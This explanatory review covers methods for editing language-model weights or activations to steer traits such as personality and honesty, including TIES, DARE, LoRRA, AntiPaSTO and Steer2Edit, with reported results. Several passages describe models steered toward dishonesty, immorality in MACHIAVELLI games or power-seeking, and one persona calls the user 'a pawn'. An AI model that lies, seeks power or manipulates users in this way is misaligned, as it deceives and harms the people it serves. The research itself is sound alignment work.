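Suppose three vectors change one weight by +0.60, −0.40 and +0.01. A plain average gives +0.07, which almost erases both large changes. TIES trims the 0.01, picks the positive sign because 0.60 is larger than 0.40, and returns +0.60, so the first vector keeps its full effect on this weight and the second has none.

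On seven language tasks with T5-large, TIES scored 76.9, compared with 73.3 for plain addition and 88.1 for a single model trained on all the tasks. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from choosing the wrong signs. In a separate test on 11 tasks, taking the correct signs from a jointly trained model raised TIES from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the 73.1 that model scored.

DARE, from Yu and colleagues, deletes changes at random. It sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, about a tenth of the changes survive, and each becomes ten times as large. Suppose 1,000 changes each add 0.001 to some number inside the model, for a total of 1. After DARE, about 100 remain and each adds 0.01, so the total is still about 1. In general, the expected change is the same as before:

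(1 − p) × Δ/(1 − p) + p × 0 = Δ

Yu and colleagues could usually remove 90% of the changes with little loss, and up to 99% in the largest models. DARE helps with merging because two thinned vectors rarely change the same weight. At p = 0.9, both keep their change to a given weight only 1% of the time. The method fails when the changes are large, around 0.03, as can happen after a model trains on a lot of additional text.

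### Personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied these tools to the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B ten times, once for the high end and once for the low end of each trait, using 10,000 dialogues each time. One run took about 40 minutes on two GPUs. They then subtracted the original weights from each fine-tuned model's weights to get ten task vectors.

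To measure a model's personality, the researchers told it to imagine being a real person and interviewed it with a standard 44-item questionnaire. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. On 400 responses, its ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings.

Adding one vector with coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0 changed the trait's strength closely in line with the coefficient (a correlation above 0.9), and the trait continued to strengthen beyond a coefficient of 1. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for neuron-level steering, which raises or suppresses individual activations linked to a trait. At a coefficient of 2.0, the low-agreeableness model introduced itself with "you're just a pawn in my game". The model's ability to follow instructions stayed about the same at every strength.

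Combining traits was harder. The researchers tried all 32 combinations of high and low settings for the five traits, each at four strengths. The table shows the average correlation between a trait's intended setting and its questionnaire score.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.834 | 0.883 |
| Addition with DARE | 0.646 | 0.613 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.608 |
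| TIES | 0.577 | 0.313 |
| Plain addition | 0.575 | 0.548 |
| Neuron-level steering | 0.429 | 0.327 |

Addition with DARE did clearly better than neuron-level steering, but prompting did better than both. The comparison leaves out ordinary steering vectors, so it does not show that merging beats activation addition.

Instruction-following got worse when the five coefficients added up to more than 2, so Sun and colleagues limited each one to 0.4. A user who sets all five traits therefore loses most of the range available with a single vector.

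One likely cause is that the vectors overlap. Their cosine similarities were above 0.3, whereas the image-classification vectors were nearly perpendicular. Each fine-tune had trained the model both to show a particular trait and to chat like a person with feelings.

Subtraction had the same problem. Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait, with extraversion falling from 2.80 to 1.35. Subtracting a low-trait vector should have raised the trait, but all five scores fell below those of the original model, with openness dropping from 4.24 to 3.44. Sun and colleagues describe this result as an increase because the scores were higher than those of models from which they had subtracted the high-trait vector. Some answers now included disclaimers that an AI has no feelings, a sign that the subtraction had also removed part of the model's conversational manner. This is a good argument for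 contrastive vectors, because subtracting the low-trait fine-tune from the high-trait one would cancel much of that shared manner.

The vectors also worked in models fine-tuned from the same Llama for other purposes. The high-extraversion vector raised the extraversion score of a model playing Beethoven from 2.4 to 3.9. It raised a Korean model's score from 3.15 to 4.44 and a Chinese model's from 2.25 to 3.75, although the personality training had been in English. The low-extraversion vector had much less effect on the Korean and Chinese models, lowering their scores only to 3.00 and 2.13. The vectors also changed how a model that describes images reacted to photographs.

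For these transfers, Sun and colleagues scaled the personality vector by 1.4 and the receiving model's own fine-tuning by 0.6. The transfers made the Korean model slightly worse at following instructions and the image model slightly worse at understanding images.

### From personality to honesty

The personality questionnaire measures how a model describes an imaginary person, so its answers do not show whether the model says what it believes. A highly agreeable model might even lie more often to spare people's feelings. Still, the results suggest by analogy that users could adjust an honesty edit smoothly, strengthen it beyond the level reached in training, and move it to related models, but that it would interfere with edits for other traits. Only a test such as MASK could show whether an honesty edit brings a model's statements closer to its beliefs under pressure.

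Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, did merge models trained for honesty with others trained for helpfulness, harmlessness or a mixture. But they measured honesty with HaluEval-Wild, a test of how often a model makes things up, which is closer to accuracy than to honesty. On Llama-3-8B, 12 of the 13 merging methods raised the score above the original 53.5, and the best reached 59.3, compared with 54.7 for the model trained only for honesty. On Mistral-7B, training for honesty alone raised the score from 62.2 to 65.2, but every merged model scored below the original.

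## Weight edits trained to reproduce an internal direction

Several researchers have combined contrastive weight steering, which does not use activations, with activation addition, which does not change the weights. They find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait, then train a weight edit that produces the same shift without an added vector. How well this works depends mostly on the training target, which differs across the three methods below.

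### LoRRA

Zou and colleagues developed Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) because their best steering method takes more than three times the usual computation. That method computes a new contrast vector for each text instead of using a fixed honesty vector. The model processes the text once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and the contrast vector c is the difference between the two activations. LoRRA requires this extra computation only during training.

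One training step works like this:

1. Take a question and answer from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses that isn't about honesty.
2. Run it through the original model three times: as it stands, with the truthful instruction, and with the untruthful one. This gives the activations h, h₊ and h₋.
3. Compute c = h₊ − h₋ and set the target t = h + mc.
4. Run the plain text through the model with a LoRA attached, which gives h′.
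5. Adjust the LoRA to bring h′ closer to t.

The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is the distance between h′ and t, summed over the chosen layers and only over the response tokens. Zou and colleagues write it as the unsquared distance, ‖h′ − t‖. The more common squared error, ‖h′ − t‖², is also lowest when h′ equals t.

Suppose h is (2, 1) and c is (0.4, −0.1). With m = 5, the value used for honesty, the target is (4, 0.5). If the LoRA produces (3, 1), it misses by (−1, 0.5), a squared error of 1.25. The LoRA receives only the plain text, so it has to learn to reproduce the effect of the truthful instruction, at five times the strength, without that instruction in the input.

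The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes LoRRA as training a LoRA toward a single honesty direction. The algorithm allows a fixed vector in the target, but Zou and colleagues set its coefficient to zero in their honesty experiment. Each text therefore had its own target, and the LoRA could learn a change to the activations that varies with the text.

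Training used a rank-8 LoRA on two of the attention matrices and took only 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each. The table shows how often two Llama 2 chat models then preferred the true answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Fixed vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vectors | 47.9% | 54.0% |

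LoRRA kept about two-thirds of the gain from contrast vectors and clearly outperformed the fixed vector. TruthfulQA measures accuracy, but Zou and colleagues argue that the models often represented the true answer internally even when they answered wrongly, because a direction in the activations identified the true answer more often than the models gave it.

LoRRA was also used to steer models toward or away from morality in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that counts harmful acts. Over 30 games, the 7B model's immorality score was 100.2 without steering, 93.5 when steered toward morality and 110.0 when steered away from it. For the 13B model, the scores were 96.6, 92.4 and 97.6, so steering it away from morality had almost no effect. Steering toward morality reduced each model's game reward only slightly, if at all.

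### Representation tuning

In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) compared three ways of changing honesty in Llama-2-13b-chat: adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, fine-tuning toward the vector, and fine-tuning on correct answers alone. The vectors came from true-or-false questions, half with an honest persona followed by the correct answer and half with a dishonest persona followed by the wrong one. Ackerman took the difference between the two halves' average activations, tested the resulting vectors by steering with them, and chose layers 11 to 17, at the line break just before the word "Answer".

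The main loss for fine-tuning toward the vector v is:

0.5 × (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2

The loss is 0 when the activation h points the same way as v, 0.25 when they are perpendicular, and 0.5 when they are opposite. It depends only on direction, whereas LoRRA's target fixes both the direction and the length of the new activation. Driving the loss to zero would be harmful, because an activation with a cosine of 1 is a multiple of v and carries no other information, such as what the question is about. Ackerman found that too much tuning produced gibberish, and added a second, weaker loss on the answer letter to keep the output sensible.

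All three methods did well on simple facts, where the original model already scored near the maximum. On TruthfulQA questions about superstitions and misconceptions, live steering had little effect, while fine-tuning toward the vector significantly improved the model's answers.

Ackerman then tried 20 morally ambiguous questions and 21 prompts that give the model a reason to lie. In one of these prompts, the model plays a travel agent on commission, and a customer asks whether anyone has complained about the resort. Two language models judged whether the altered model's reply or the original's was more honest, and a verdict that changed when the replies swapped places counted as a tie. The table gives the verdicts of one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each cell shows the share of prompts on which it judged the altered model more honest, then the share on which it judged the original more honest.

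| Method | Moral questions | Reasons to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Live steering | 60% / 20% | 62% / 38% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 30% / 30% | 33% / 24% |
| Fine-tuning toward the vector | 65% / 15% | 71% / 19% |

The other judge, GPT-4, gave similar results. Only fine-tuning toward the vector beat the original model by more than chance could easily explain. When GPT-4 compared the fine-tuned model directly with live steering over all 41 prompts, it rated the fine-tuned model more honest on 51% and the steered model more honest on 27%. Chance could produce that gap (p = 0.13), so it doesn't show that fine-tuning works better than live steering. The two methods also showed no clear difference when the goal was dishonesty.

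The advantage over fine-tuning on answers alone is better supported. Ackerman found that the model tuned toward the vector was more honest on 61% of the prompts, against 27% for the model trained on answers alone (p = 0.04), and the gap was much wider for dishonesty. But training on answers alone was a weak baseline, since it taught the model only to produce the letter A or B. Contrastive weight steering trains on whole written answers, which show far more of the trait. The model trained on letters also seems to have learned something else, because its activations were less similar to the honesty vector than the original model's, even though its answers were correct more often.

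Training on text from a steered model can put a direction into the weights, even without a loss on activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned models on the output of a model with a vector added to its activations. Within 1,000 steps, the new models' activations had shifted in the direction of that vector, with a similarity above 0.5 for every trait. This happened even with random vectors.

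Ackerman paid much less attention to side effects. The tuned models predicted Wikipedia text about as well as the original, which Ackerman took as a sign that they were still generally useful. Readers of an early version objected that this check was too limited and asked for standard tests of ability, which Ackerman agreed the method needed. Another objection was to the claim that the honesty-tuned model resisted later steering toward dishonesty, because the steering used the same vector as the training, which gave that model an advantage over the one trained on answers. Ackerman also noticed that the tuned models seemed more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

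### AntiPaSTO's training signal

AntiPaSTO, by Clark, tries to get both directions from one adapter. At m = 1 the adapter should make the model more honest, and at m = −1 less honest. (The name is short for "Anti-Parallel Subspace Training for Ordered steering".)

The training data are 800 pairs of prompts like the one about the capital of France, and every prompt ends before the model answers. If the model would say "Paris" after one prompt and "Berlin" after the other, its activations must already differ in a way that determines the answer, and Clark trains the adapter on that difference. Training on finished answers would tie the adapter to their wording. Some of the information that determines the answer may be in the activations of earlier tokens, which Clark's method doesn't use.

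Clark objects to simply averaging the differences into a steering vector, because a direction can separate honest prompts from dishonest ones without controlling what the model does. Zou and colleagues had found that their logistic regression direction separated pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones best, but adding it barely changed the model's output. Logistic regression directions don't always fail to steer, since the April 2026 experiments on honesty used one successfully.

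Instead of fixing a direction in advance, Clark trains the adapter to change the gap between the two prompts. Let d be the honest activation minus the dishonest one in the original model. With the adapter at m = 1, this gap changes by some amount δ₊, and at m = −1 it changes by δ₋. The core of the loss is:

cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d)

Suppose d is (1, 0). If the gap grows to (1.5, 0) at m = 1 and shrinks to (0.5, 0) at m = −1, the changes are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). Their cosines with d are 1 and −1, so the product is −1, the lowest possible value. If the gap grows at both settings, the product is 1, the worst value. Changes of (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5) are opposite to each other but perpendicular to d, so the product is 0.

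Clark multiplies this by the share of each change that falls within an eight-dimensional subspace. The subspace consists of directions that distinguish the two prompts, that the adapter can write to, and that carry information the middle layers compute but later layers don't use. Clark added the last condition hoping to recover things the model represents internally but doesn't express. Changes outside the subspace dilute the score, and the more consistent dimensions within it get more weight.

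### Limits on the shift

The core loss uses cosines, which don't depend on length, so a change could score well on it even if it were too small to affect any answer or large enough to wreck the text. Clark adds two constraints, each of which has no effect as long as the model satisfies it.

The first limits how much probability can move between possible next tokens. Write p₀ for the original model's probabilities and p for the steered model's. The total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

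TV = ½ Σ |p − p₀|

The limit depends on how uncertain the original model was, as measured by its entropy H:

limit = 0.3 × √(H + 0.1)

If the original model put all its probability on one token, H is 0 and only about 9% of the probability may move. In the earlier example, steering changed yes from 0.9 to 0.6 and no from 0.1 to 0.4, a total variation of 0.3. The entropy of the original answer is 0.33, which sets the limit at about 0.20, so this shift is penalized. The penalty rises steeply as the shift approaches its maximum of 1, and the worst tokens dominate the total, so a few garbled words are penalized heavily even among many normal ones.

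Clark also derives a guarantee for whole answers, that the chance of a steered answer departing from the original is at most the sum of the limits for its tokens. This guarantee is weak because each limit is at least 0.095, so for answers of 11 tokens or more the sum exceeds 1 and rules nothing out.

The second constraint is on the order of the preference gap, g, which Clark defines for each pair as the log-probability of the honest side minus that of the dishonest side. Training penalises the adapter unless g at m = 0 lies between its values at m = −1 and m = 1. g can either rise or fall with m, because the loss doesn't specify which end is honest. In some runs m = 1 corresponds to dishonesty, so the user has to check on a small set of examples after training. Clark switches this constraint on only halfway through training. Without the delay, the benchmark score fell from about 15 to below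 1.

### A rotation inside the weights

The adapter changes matrices that write to the residual stream, namely the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP. Clark first splits each matrix W by singular value decomposition into a main part, USVᵀ, and a remainder, W_res. The edited matrix is:

W′(m) = U (S + mΔS) R(m) Vᵀ + W_res

Reading from right to left, which is the order in which the matrices act on an activation:

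- Vᵀ measures how far the activation extends along each of 128 input directions, which gives a list of 128 numbers.
- R(m) rotates that list, which mixes the numbers but keeps the list's overall length.
- S multiplies each number by the strength that the original matrix gave it, and mΔS raises or lowers that strength by a learned amount.
- U turns each number into a multiple of an output direction and adds them up.
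- W_res handles the rest of the activation as before.

At m = 0 the rotation does nothing and W′ equals W. Training learns ΔS and a matrix A whose entries are the negatives of their mirror images across the diagonal. The Cayley formula turns A into a rotation, with I as the matrix that leaves everything unchanged:

R(m) = (I − mA/2)(I + mA/2)⁻¹

This form ensures that R(−m) exactly undoes R(m). Clark also caps the angle at 60 degrees in one part of the paper and at 90 in another.

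An example with two directions shows how this differs from adding a constant. Suppose the strengths in S are 3 and 1, ΔS is zero, and R(1) rotates by 30 degrees. Without the edit, an activation that gives the list (1, 0) produces (3, 0). The rotation changes the list to (0.87, 0.5) and the output to (2.6, 0.5), so the edit adds (−0.4, 0.5). An activation that gives (0, 2) produces (0, 2) without the edit and (−3, 1.73) with it, so the edit adds (−3, −0.27). A steering vector, which Xu and colleagues show is equivalent to a change in the bias b, would add the same vector to both outputs.

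The example also shows that reversing the sign of m doesn't exactly reverse the effect. At m = −1 the first activation produces (2.6, −0.5). The second number has changed sign, but the first drops from 3 to 2.6 for either sign of m. The mismatch is small for small angles, which is one reason for the cap.

AntiPaSTO's loss suits this kind of edit because it mainly favours edits that treat the honest and dishonest prompts differently. If an adapter added the same vector to both activations where Clark measures the gap between them, neither the gap nor the loss would change. The adapter acts mostly on earlier layers, though, and a constant added there can still affect the gap through the non-linear steps in between.

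Steering a trait may not require such edits. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) took LoRAs trained on four traits and replaced what each one added with its average, a constant. Across 18 models, the LoRAs kept 88% of their effect with only this constant and 33% with only the varying part. Ordinary trait adapters thus behave much like steering vectors, so support for rotation has to come from AntiPaSTO's own experiments.

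Each value needs its own adapter, which takes about an hour to train on one A100 (a data-centre GPU) for models of up to 4 billion parameters. Averaging activations to get a steering vector takes seconds.

### Ablations

Clark removed or replaced one part of the method at a time on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. The score, Steering F1, rises when moral verdicts flip in the intended direction and falls when they flip the wrong way or when answers to unrelated questions change. The table shows averages over three runs, except for the version without rotation, which had two.

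| Version | Steering F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.4 ± 5.5 |
| No ordering constraint | 17.5 ± 4.5 |
| All subspace dimensions count equally | 14.2 ± 6.4 |
| No change to strengths (ΔS) | 10.7 ± 7.3 |
| Random subspace for the loss | 8.3 ± 7.6 |
| No limit on probability shift | 5.2 ± 3.8 |
| Random choice of the 128 directions | 1.8 ± 1.7 |
| LoRA in place of the SVD adapter | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
| No rotation | 0.2 |

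Elsewhere in the paper, Clark reports 31.2 for the full method on the same model, so these scores are comparable only with one another. The drops at the bottom of the table are far larger than the spread between runs, but those near the top are not, and three runs are too few to show whether the ordering constraint helps.

The paper describes every component as "load-bearing", but its list of limitations suggests that some may not be, and gives the SVD adapter as the example. The results in the table suggest that the ordering constraint may not be needed but that the SVD adapter is, since replacing it with a LoRA removed almost the whole effect. The evidence on rotation is also less clear than the score of 0.2 implies, because Clark's summary of failed ideas reports "some improvement" from an adapter that had learned strengths but no rotation.

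### Why LoRA fails here and works elsewhere

Clark tried LoRA with ranks of 8, 32 and 96, several learning rates, and separate adapters for the two directions, and also tried five related kinds of adapter. Every adapter either learned nothing or lowered the loss without steering the model. Clark concludes that the problem is fundamental to learning in weight space.

That conclusion is too broad. LoRRA and contrastive weight steering both work with LoRAs. In image generation, Concept Sliders trains a LoRA to imitate the difference between a model's predictions for two opposite prompts. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) explains that applying this LoRA with a negative coefficient suppresses the concept. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) is closest to Clark's design. It trains one LoRA with both a positive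 and a negative coefficient, and the sign determines whether the lights in a picture are on or off. Lights are a much simpler target than honesty, but the result shows that a LoRA can work in both directions.

AntiPaSTO's adapter is itself a low-rank weight edit. For any fixed m, the change it makes is:

W′(m) − W = U [ (S + mΔS) R(m) − S ] Vᵀ

This matrix has rank at most 128, so a LoRA of rank 128 could store the same change exactly. Clark's largest LoRA had rank 96, but that difference in rank is unlikely to explain a fall from 21.4 to 1.0. More probably, LoRA can represent a suitable edit, but training on this loss doesn't find one.

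There are a few plausible reasons. LoRRA gives every activation a definite target, and contrastive weight steering trains each direction separately on written answers. AntiPaSTO's loss specifies only directions, so there are more ways to satisfy it without steering the model. A LoRA can also add an arbitrarily large vector, whereas a rotation can't lengthen the vector it acts on. And if LoRAs work mainly by adding a constant, a loss based on the gap between two prompts gives them little to learn from. Clark's ablations can't separate these explanations because they change the adapter but keep the same loss. Training the SVD adapter on LoRRA's loss and running contrastive weight steering on the same model and dilemmas would both help.

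### Seeds and model families

AntiPaSTO's results vary a lot with the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values. The standard deviation over three seeds is typically 5 to 7 points. Many runs also steer more easily in one direction than the other. Clark checked 500 runs to see whether this reflected stable preferences in the models, but only 8% of questions leaned the same way across seeds. Qwen3 models were a partial exception because they were consistently easier to push toward dishonesty.

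With default settings, the score fell as models grew. In the Gemma 3 family it was 38.7 at 270 million parameters, 31.2 at 1 billion and 5.5 at 4 billion. Qwen3 scored 11.2 at 0.6 billion and 9.3 at 4 billion. Above that size most starting points failed, so Clark searched for better settings and reported the best runs, which scored 43.9 for Gemma-3-12B and 25.7 for Qwen3-14B. These runs show that the method can work on larger models, but their scores aren't comparable with the small models' averages. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 9.4 even after a search, and Clark has no explanation.

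How a model was previously trained may also matter. Clark tested OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. The base model scored 0.0, the final chat version 0.3 and the final reasoning version 6.4. Clark suggests that safety training makes a model harder to steer and that reasoning training doesn't. This is still a guess, because the differences are small and the scores vary a lot between seeds.

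## The view that both are one kind of operation

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues argue that the contrast between changing weights and adding to activations is overstated. Researchers usually study fine-tuning, LoRA and activation addition separately, with different goals and tests, but Xu and colleagues treat all three as ways of adding a term to an activation. Their algebra is sound for a single layer and a single input, but the evidence is mixed on whether it carries over to whole models.

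### One formula for a single layer

An intervention on a layer's basic step, Wh + b, can change the matrix, the bias or both, each with its own coefficient:

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Subtracting the original output leaves the change in the outgoing activation:

Δh = m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb

In activation addition, ΔW is zero and Δb is the steering vector v, so the change is m₂v. In LoRA, Δb is zero and ΔW is BA, so the change is m₁BAh. Fine-tuning the whole layer can change both terms.

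Activation addition that adds a vector v to a layer's output at every token is exactly equivalent to raising the layer's bias by v, so anyone could save the steered model as an ordinary model with different biases. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) points out that bias tuning usually acts before the layer adds its result to the residual stream, while a steering vector usually acts after. For a constant vector, the order makes no difference unless the model rescales the layer's result before adding it to the stream. A fixed bias acts equally on every token, so it can't reproduce a vector that acts only on the answer, or only on tokens with a low projection.

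The reverse does not hold, because BAh depends on h. Suppose a layer receives only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The steering vector (0.5, 0) shifts both, while a rank-one edit with 0.5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere shifts (1, 0) by (0.5, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. The single vector that best approximates this edit is the average of the two shifts, (0.25, 0), which moves (1, 0) only half as far as the edit does and also moves (0, 1).

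The imitation is much better when the inputs have more in common. If they are (1.1, 0) and (0.9, 1), the same edit adds 0.55 and 0.45 to the first number, and the vector (0.5, 0) misses by 0.05 each time. This may be why, in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trait LoRAs kept 88% of their effect when a constant replaced what they added.

### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the methods also behave alike. They intervened at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared retraining the MLP's second matrix, training a LoRA on that matrix, and adding a vector to the residual stream. The tasks were a classification test of psychopathic tendencies, open-ended questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. Each query came with two matched answers, one expressing the concept and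 the other its opposite.

The analysis separates preference, which is the model's lean toward the concept, from utility, which is its ability to give a coherent and relevant answer at all. Preference log-odds are the usual log( P₊ / P₋ ), where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the two matched answers. Utility log-odds compare the chance of either answer with the chance of anything else:

utility log-odds = log( (P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋) )

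Suppose P₊ is 0.03 and P₋ is 0.01. Preference is then 1.10 and utility is −3.18. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference doubles to 2.20, but utility falls to −4.60 because the model is now a quarter as likely to write either answer. One weakness of the utility measure is that a good answer in other words lowers it. The method also assumes that preference and utility are independent, so that answers on either side of the concept are equally easy to write well.

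On both models, all three forms gave curves of much the same shape. As m moved away from zero, preference log-odds changed linearly at first, then nonlinearly, and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and declined in both directions, although moving m very slightly away from zero sometimes raised it a little. So a weight edit at a single layer does not avoid the trade-off between trait strength and text quality.

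The task scores were also close. The table gives them for ordinary fine-tuning, with Gemma before the slash and Qwen after it. A language model graded power-seeking from 0 to 4. The AxBench score, from 0 to 2, combines ratings for the concept, fluency and instruction-following.

| Form | Psychopathy accuracy | Power-seeking | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50% / 50% | 1.87 / 2.24 | 0.50 / 0.47 |
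| Whole matrix | 100% / 97% | 3.50 / 3.53 | 1.45 / 1.13 |
| LoRA | 100% / 99% | 3.41 / 3.05 | 1.52 / 1.32 |
| Trained vector | 97% / 97% | 3.30 / 3.58 | 1.45 / 1.58 |
| Difference of means | 53% / 55% | 2.95 / 3.17 | 1.06 / 1.00 |

The largest gap is between trained vectors and vectors made by averaging activations. Both have the same size and act in the same place, but the trained ones worked far better, especially on the psychopathy test. This complicates most comparisons of the two approaches to honesty, because the usual weight edit is trained and the usual honesty vector is an average, so if the weight edit does better, the reason may be the training rather than the change to the weights.

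The training objective also mattered. A method that trains only for a preference between the two answers reached 91 to 99% on the psychopathy test with Gemma, but left power-seeking scores between 1.87 and 1.93 in all three forms, about where they started. Xu and colleagues' objective, SPLIT, trains the model to keep both answers likely and adds a penalty when the preference gap is too small. It gave the best or joint best scores for psychopathy and power-seeking in every form on both models.

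### Leaving the usual region

Xu and colleagues explain the shared trade-off in terms of where activations normally lie. They assume that when a model handles a text well, a layer's activations stay in or near a small region of activation space, which they call a manifold. The later layers have learned to process activations from that region. A small push changes the trait while keeping the activations near the manifold, but a large one moves them too far away for the later layers to process reliably.

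They express this as a validity factor D, which ranges from 0 to 1:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the coefficient at which the activation lies in the region, L sets how far it can move before validity drops much, and p sets how steeply it drops. Positive and negative coefficients have separate values of all three. The two log-odds are then:

preference log-odds = (αm + β)D(m) + c

utility log-odds = γD(m) + c′

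The number α measures how well the push lines up with the trait, β and γ describe the unsteered model, and c and c′ are constants. With m₀ = 0, L = 100, p = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = c = 0, preference is 0.5 at m = 1, 3.5 at m = 10, 4.9 at m = 50 and 5.0 at m = 100, so it rises steadily and then flattens. Over the same values of m, D falls from almost 1 to 0.71, 0.20 and 0.10, which lowers utility.

These formulas fit the measured curves well, with R² above 0.95 in most cases (1 is a perfect fit). But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, which make a smooth curve easy to fit. On test questions, R² was only 0.70 for one of the Qwen LoRAs. A good fit also doesn't show that activations have left a region, because something else could make the later layers fail in the same pattern.

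The account also assumes that the push has almost no component along whatever direction governs utility, and that it always points the same way. A steering vector always pushes in the same direction, but a LoRA's push can change direction with the input. Xu and colleagues add that very large models may not have such a tidy region, and that they mostly tested attributes such as sentiment and style.

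### From weight edits to vectors

If a weight edit amounts to a push on the activations, it should be possible to calculate that push. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, do so for LoRAs. They train one LoRA for each behaviour and add them with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on:

W(s) = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + …

The activation at a given layer now depends on both the text x and the list of strengths s. A Taylor expansion splits it into the original activation, a part proportional to the strengths, and a remainder r:

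h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + J(x)s + r

Each column of the matrix J(x) is the rate at which the activation changes as one LoRA's strength increases, so it is a steering vector for that LoRA's behaviour on the text x. Averaging J over many texts gives one vector per behaviour, and the user combines behaviours by adding their vectors.

This introduces two errors. One comes from dropping the remainder, which has the bound:

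|r| ≤ ½ |s|² × Σ max |Hᵢ|

Hᵢ holds the second derivatives of the i-th number in the activation, which measure how sharply that number curves as the strengths change. The maximum covers all strengths between zero and s. In the toy network of 32 multiplications, if every multiplier rises by 0.1%, the first-order estimate is 1.032 and the true output is 1.0325. With a rise of 10%, the estimate is 4.2 and the true output is 21.

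The other error comes from averaging over texts. Its mean square is at most R²Q²/2, where R is the greatest distance between two inputs and Q is the fastest rate at which J changes with the input. In the example with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), R² is 2 and Q is 0.5, so the bound is 0.25, while the actual value is 0.0625. The remainder in this example is zero because one matrix is exactly linear in its strength, so the entire error comes from using one vector for two inputs.

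Kunda and colleagues also built a merging method, HeRD-Merging, to reduce both errors. It adds small correction matrices that take effect only when several behaviours are switched on together.

They tested the vectors on three behaviours: explaining things through overblown analogies, answering in bullet points, and writing in ornate, archaic language. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-4-E2B each answered 100 prompts under all eight combinations of these behaviours, and trained classifiers checked which behaviours appeared. The table shows how often a behaviour appeared when it was switched on, alone or with others, averaged over the models. The last two columns use HeRD-Merging.

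| Behaviour | Difference of means | First-order vectors | Merged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 2.1% | 19.8% | 74.8% |
| Bullet points | 42.9% | 65.9% | 94.4% |
| Ornate language | 37.3% | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| Average | 27.4% | 46.4% | 79.9% |

When the LoRAs were simply added instead of combined with HeRD-Merging, the averages were 42.6% for vectors and 78.2% for merged weights. The best existing steering method averaged 30.3%. Most of the improvement over existing methods came from Qwen, where first-order vectors reached 64.7% and the best existing method reached 25.4%. The lead was 3.3 points on Mistral and 0.7 on Gemma. The scores pool single and combined behaviours, so they don't show how much worse the vectors perform when combined.

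Vectors derived from the LoRAs thus achieved a little over half of what the merged weights did. Part of the shortfall could be because the vectors acted at one layer and the merged weights at all of them. Steering every layer raised Qwen to 81.2%, fairly close to its 92.4% with merged weights. But Gemma reached only 34.3%, compared with 68.5% with merged weights, and Mistral fell from 42.5% to 35.4%, compared with 78.9% with merged weights. One plausible reason is that each vector describes a small change to the unsteered model, but steering the earlier layers changes the input to the later ones.

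The vectors did worst on analogies. An analogy has to suit the question, so adding the same vector every time is less likely to produce one than to produce bullet points, which change every answer in much the same way. An honest answer also has to suit the question, but none of these experiments tested honesty.

### From vectors to weight edits

LoRRA and representation tuning put a direction into the weights by training. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, do it with a formula. They first compute a difference of means for the attention part and the MLP of every layer. Then they edit each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up the attention part) and each MLP neuron separately. Every such component has a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, and it receives a rank-one edit:

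ΔW = λukᵀ

For an input h, this adds λ(k·h)u to what the component writes. The formula fixes the three parts as follows:

- u is the steering vector v, scaled to length 1, so the edit writes only along v.
- k is Wᵀv, scaled to length 1. This makes k·h proportional to how much the component already writes along v for that input.
- λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's average output. It equals sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)), where the user chooses ρ and α to control how large and how widespread the edits are.

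With ρ = 0.3 and α = 0.5, a component with g = 0.30 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.21 gets λ = −0.4, and one with g = 0.10 is unchanged. The method amplifies components that usually write toward the trait, damps those that usually write against it, and leaves weakly related ones unchanged.

In the earlier example, where W leaves every input unchanged, the vector (0.5, 0) gives u = k = (1, 0). If λ is 0.5, the result is the edit that shifts (1, 0) but not (0, 1). The translation changes the vector's effect, since the vector moved both inputs. It is meant to improve on the vector by leaving inputs unrelated to the trait unchanged.

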